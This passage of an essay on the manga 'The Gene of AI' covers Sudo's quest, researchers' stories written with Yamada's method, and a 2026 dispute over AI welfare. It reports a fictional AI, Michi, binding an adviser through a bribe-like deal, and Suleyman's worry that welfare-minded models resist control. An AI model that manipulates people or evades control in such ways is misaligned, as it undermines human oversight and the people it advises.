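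Fukuchi and colleagues think that resolving such a conflict requires understanding both sides, and here the other side is anyone waiting for the answer. It would be hard to tell a sick person that a cure must come more slowly so that researchers can enjoy finding it. The scholar's better argument is that Sudo's kind of trust needs people who can judge whether the AI's results are good. If researchers hand over all the work, in time there will be fewer of them, and the record will become harder to check as people depend on it more.

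### *Red Queen* and the price of Michi's help

In *Red Queen*, Sudo leaves his practice to look for the copy of his mother's mind. In Akita Shoten's synopsis, which AniProject carries in translation, many countries are peaceful, but conflicts over AI smoulder in Africa, where both humans and humanoids are dying. Sudo learns that an important "thing" he has been looking for is in one of the conflict zones, and he trades his scalpel for a gun. "Thing" is an odd word for someone's mother, presumably chosen to avoid a spoiler.

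At the end of the anime, Michi tells Sudo that the copy is probably in Robisia, a fictional war-torn country, and offers him travel money, weapons, training and any other support he needs. In return, Sudo will join Michi's advisers once he has found her. He accepts, and turns out to be naturally good with firearms.

The reason Michi wants Sudo so badly is unclear. Jones, in *The Gene of AI Episode 11*, suggested that Michi is planning an update and thinking about how society should treat people like Tu Fui, who is in prison after her father illegally copied her from Risa. Sudo knows about such people from his clinic, the black market and his own family. Jones also noticed that Sudo and Michi look alike, and half expected one to be a copy of the other. Anime Rants recalled that Kaoru, who tells Sudo about the deal, said Sudo is not a normal human, and guessed that he is some kind of hybrid.

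If Jones is right about the update, it is encouraging that Michi wants advice from a doctor who has spent years on humanoids' problems. But the deal undermines that advice, because an adviser is most useful when free to say no, and Sudo will be in Michi's debt over his mother. Lost in Anime called the offer a bribe. It is also a small example of what Gohongi described. Michi gets Sudo to leave his job, cross the world and then come back to work for it, not through mind control but by offering information he badly wants. Michi does at least state its terms, so Sudo can refuse them, which nobody could do if Gohongi were right.

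Almost everyone close to Sudo thinks he is making a mistake. Seto calls him foolish, and his mother, still in prison, tells him to stop living in the past. He hurts Risa by calling her an outsider and later apologises. Lost in Anime's review of the finale took his side, arguing that if humanoids are feeling beings with the same moral claims as humans, he can't simply abandon this version of his mother. The argument is good, but it would apply equally to every other stolen copy, and Sudo isn't setting out to rescue the others.

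She stands out because she is his mother, or remembers being his mother. Moody objected that the copy never brought him up, but she would remember doing so until the day the copy was made. The daughter from the backup case, who has got used to her restored mother, tells Sudo that in the end her mum is still her mum. Jones, in *The Gene of AI Episode 12*, took this to mean that people's connections make them who they are. That is awkward advice for Sudo, who has had no contact with the copy for 25 years and is leaving the people he is connected to. Risa eventually supports him anyway. Lost in Anime thought she was right, because staying would have made him even more a prisoner of his past.

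The search puts Sudo in a different position from the one he holds in the single cases. At the clinic he can usually weigh both sides because he is on neither, and once somebody decides, he moves on to another patient. In the search, the problem is his own, and other people bear some of the consequences. He leaves his patients to Seto, who gave Matsumura false memories and lived off the payments. Readers also tend to want the hero of a quest to succeed, which makes it harder to ask whether he should have gone. That is a point in favour of the self-contained stories that Jones preferred, though Lost in Anime admired how the finale tied the plot to the themes of the earlier episodes.

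The move abroad lets the story raise questions that the clinic could not. Jones guessed that it would turn to the effects of technology on poor and war-torn countries, and assumed that Sudo wouldn't become a gun-toting action hero. Akita Shoten's synopsis supports the guess but casts some doubt on the assumption. Sudo told the murderer that trust in super-advanced AI comes from experience, and in Japan that experience has mostly been good. By the same rule, someone who grew up in Robisia during a war over AI could have good reason to distrust it.

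## What Yamada says about real AI, and the researchers who borrowed the method

Sudo trusts super-advanced AI because people have found it reliable. Yamada's public comments don't establish whether Yamada feels the same way about real AI. The best-documented ones are about how to invent stories about technology, and Yamada made them to a group of researchers who wanted to try it.

### Yamada in public

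Interviews with Yamada about real AI from the years of the first series are hard to find. Yamada's comments on the subject are easier to find from around the new year of 2020, when the Information Processing Society of Japan ran a special issue of its magazine on futures that researchers had imagined with Yamada's method. Yamada drew a short manga for the issue, *SF漫画の作りかた* ("How to Make Science Fiction Manga"), and met the contributors to discuss their work.

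Hitachi's research and development group has also interviewed Yamada, for a series that looks for early signs of how people may come to think and behave. According to Hitachi's undated summary, the interview was about how people and AI can live together. Its topic labels include the diversity of AIs, "super AI", human rights for AIs and robots, and what comes after the singularity, the point at which AI surpasses humans. The labels don't show what position Yamada took on these topics. The manga deals with all of them too, so Yamada may have been explaining the fictional world as much as predicting the real one.

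Reviews of the 2023 anime focus on the work rather than Yamada's opinions, though some critics mentioned chatbots, which had just become popular.

On March 27, 2026, five weeks before the English edition came out, Yamada gave the keynote at a seminar on manga and technology in San Francisco. The keynote was a 30-minute conversation with a marketing manager from Orange, the edition's publisher, according to the programme from the Japan Society of Northern California. The Consulate General of Japan in San Francisco reports in *"Gene of Creativity" Manga and Technology Seminar* (2026) that Yamada talked about working as a technology journalist and how this had affected the series. In a separate panel, Albert Webson, a research scientist at the AI company Anthropic, and Shoko Ugaki, Orange's chief executive, discussed AI in the manga industry.

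Yamada would have been an interesting addition to that panel, because the subject is contentious among manga artists. Those who announce that they use generative AI can expect heavy criticism online. The manga scene's attitude to AI was one reason Inio Asano put the series *Mujina Into the Deep* on hiatus, according to Automaton's *Goodnight Punpun creator Inio Asano says the manga scene's attitude towards AI*. Yamada's manga reached English readers through a company that uses AI for translation, which weakly suggests that Yamada doesn't reject such tools outright, though a publisher has its own reasons for making such a deal.

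None of these accounts includes Yamada's views on whether machines could have minds or deserve rights, how far people should depend on AI, how it will affect jobs, or how dangerous it is. They also don't show whether the arrival of capable chatbots, about seven years after the first chapter, changed any of Yamada's views.

### Thirteen researchers and a plotting guide

The special issue's editors saw a revival of interest in science fiction. Fukuchi and colleagues attributed it partly to the worldwide success of Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, and partly to advances in AI and virtual reality that made people both hopeful and uneasy. Some companies had begun inviting science fiction writers to help them work out a vision of the future. Researchers usually had to keep to sober, realistic forecasts, and the editors wanted to hear what they would say if they could speculate a little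 more freely.

According to the editors, Yamada's method is to start from a technology that has already spread through society and ask what trouble it would cause. The trouble can be as small as the rakugo apprentice's wish to feel hungry. The writer then has to look for a solution, which won't be convincing unless the writer understands the people on both sides. The editors think readers also get a better feel for both sides as the story draws them in.

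Thirteen researchers from universities and from laboratories such as those of the telecoms company NTT agreed to try it. Each read an explanation of the method by Yamada, who later turned this explanation into the short manga. They then imagined that their own theory or technology had developed and become part of everyday life, invented an incident it might cause, and worked out how the incident would end. They could submit anything from a plot outline to a finished short story. After submitting their drafts, they met Yamada to discuss one another's pieces, and could revise afterwards. The editors admit they worried about what they would get. The pieces dealt with sensation, life, consciousness and personality, among other things.

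The emphasis on both sides of a conflict particularly suits Hirotaka Osawa, one of the editors, who studies how people form relationships with robots and AI. In Keio University's *Rewriting Unreasonable Reality into "Your Own World"* (2026), Osawa describes this work as "designing 'relationships'".

At the meeting, Yamada and the researchers discussed what each of twelve pieces meant and how it might affect real society. According to the abstract of the published record, Yamada also told them about parts of the fictional world that never appeared in the manga. The abstract gives no details of either discussion. The full record, seven pages in the January 2020 issue, is probably the best place to look for Yamada's opinions on particular real technologies.

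### A robot at a funeral

One of the contributors was Ryuma Niiyama, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo who studies soft robots and how intelligence depends on having a body. In *眠るアンドロイドのお葬式* ("Funeral for a Sleeping Android"), Niiyama (新山, 2020) identifies the characters only by initials. G, a brilliant graduate student, turns up at a lab meeting two months after his girlfriend S died in a road accident abroad. He asks his professor for 100 million yen to rebuild her as a robot. The professor agrees, provided G can show the lab a finished robot within a year.

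G realises that a permanent life-size double would distress even S's family, so he plans a blank humanoid that takes on her appearance only when needed, like an *itako*, a traditional Japanese medium who speaks for the dead. Artificial muscles will move it. Its flesh will be "programmable matter", a clay-like substance whose shape and colour a computer can control, which nobody has yet made. To reconstruct her personality he needs videos, diaries and chat logs, and asking her friends for them is the hardest part of the work. H, her best friend, hands over their private chats and then tells him to reconsider. H argues that he should be mourning S and that he is lying to himself without noticing.

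He also throws out his whole team after catching a friend copying the recipes for the artificial muscles, apparently for a paper. A month later, the blank figure turns into S and asks what he has been doing while she was away. He recognises the moment from a video of a walk they once took in a park. Overjoyed, he suggests going outside, and the robot twists its arms and shrieks until he shuts it down.

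However often he rebuilds the neural network, it can only repeat what S once did and said. When he fills the gaps with data from other people, the result feels borrowed. He then hopes that a robot body shaped like hers will move as she did, but the same body could move in far too many ways. He realizes that a person's words and actions come from their whole life.

In the end he invites her parents and friends to the lab. The robot lies as if asleep among flowers, photograph albums and her belongings, and he asks everyone to share their memories of her. This is a good answer to H, because the robot that was supposed to replace mourning gives people an occasion to mourn. Niiyama then makes the scene slightly less comforting. The professor, who has just been kind about the failure, privately thinks the robot was good value and schemes to keep G on for a doctorate. The robot's brain has been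 running the whole time, has taken in every conversation in the room, and is rapidly learning to understand other minds.

G has much less to work with than Sudo. The mind of Sudo's mother survives as a copy, but only recordings are left of S. S never agreed to the project. Her only comment on the idea was a joke she made after a film, when she said that G wouldn't be sad if she died because he could build a robot just like her. The joke hurt him. The mourners don't know that they are teaching a robot with their memories, and they haven't agreed to it either.

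The assignment was to imagine a technology after it had spread through society, but the technology in this story stays in a basement. The story mentions the wider world only once, when it describes a past craze for AI versions of dead actors, singers and manga artists, which appealed to nostalgia and didn't last. Niiyama had a real example available. A few weeks before the magazine received the story in October 2019, the broadcaster NHK had used AI to recreate the singer Hibari Misora, who died in 1989, performing a new song.

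### What an imagined future can show

This story predicted the conflict better than the engineering. G succeeds in making programmable flesh but fails to get his network to say anything new, while real engineers have had the opposite experience. A current language model with S's chat logs could easily write messages she never sent, though G might still complain that they don't sound like her. So a specialist in robots misjudged which half of the project would be harder. But companies already sell chatbots based on the dead, and H's objection applies to them almost unchanged.

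Fukuchi and colleagues rightly present the pieces as free imagination, distinct from the research surveys the magazine usually prints. A story can raise a problem nobody has thought about, and a researcher can add details an outsider wouldn't know. The most convincing parts of Niiyama's piece are the details of lab life, such as the smelly basement nobody wants to work in and the colleague who is after a paper.

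A story can't show how likely its events are, and a good one may even mislead readers about this. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe asking two groups of professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Adding an event can't make a scenario more likely, yet the second group gave higher estimates, presumably because an invasion supplies a reason for the break. Yamada's method requires this sort of detail, in which one event plausibly leads to another.

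The instructions also shaped the results, because the researchers had to invent an incident and work out how it ended. Their thirteen futures are therefore no evidence that trouble is coming or that people will cope with it. The editors hoped that anyone could use the method to imagine an appealing future, but to find out whether Yamada's guide helped, they would have had to compare these pieces with some by researchers who hadn't read it. The characters who object to a technology in these stories were also invented by its developers. Niiyama gives H a strong case, but a real bereaved friend might have made a different one.

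### Rights for AI in 2026

Hitachi's list of topics included human rights for AIs and robots. In 2026, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a much smaller step, a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Anthropic's models. Anthropic announced the ban on October 8, and it took effect on November 12. *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that the ban applies only in extreme cases, and users may still get frustrated, write dark fiction or do research. Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, that is, whether what happens to them matters for their own sake.

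Suleyman argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", as TechSpot (December 2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*. He says models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control. That concern could be right even if he is wrong about consciousness. Anthropic's ban is a rule for users and needn't involve telling a model anything, but developers train models on vast amounts of public text, which now includes news of the ban.

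Okamoto (2025), in *Legal Personality and AI Rights of AGI*, expects rights to have nearly the opposite effect. He sees rights for AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of the intellectual work a person can) as mainly for the AI's own benefit, but thinks they could also help humans live alongside a superintelligence. To base policy on either man's claims, policymakers would need evidence about how capable systems behave when people treat them as having interests.

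Culture can't be the whole explanation for these disagreements, because Anthropic and Microsoft are both American. One cultural explanation comes from *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会* (植田 and 木村, 2017), which contrasts Hollywood films with Japanese anime on whether a robot can have a mind, and links the Western view to a Christian tradition in which only humans have one.

Yamada's reported comments don't favour either company, but the stories can be compared with the dispute. Anthropic's rule is much closer to a law against cruelty to animals than to the equality that humanoids have, because it restrains people without making the model a legal person. A rule like that might have helped Perm, the robot at school who was afraid of box cutters, without anyone first having to decide whether he was a person.

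Suleyman's worry about control hardly applies to the humanoids, because they have built-in limits. The super-advanced AIs might be hard to control, but they aren't asking for equality. Real developers may have to deal with equality and control together, since a single model could have interests of its own and also be too capable to control.
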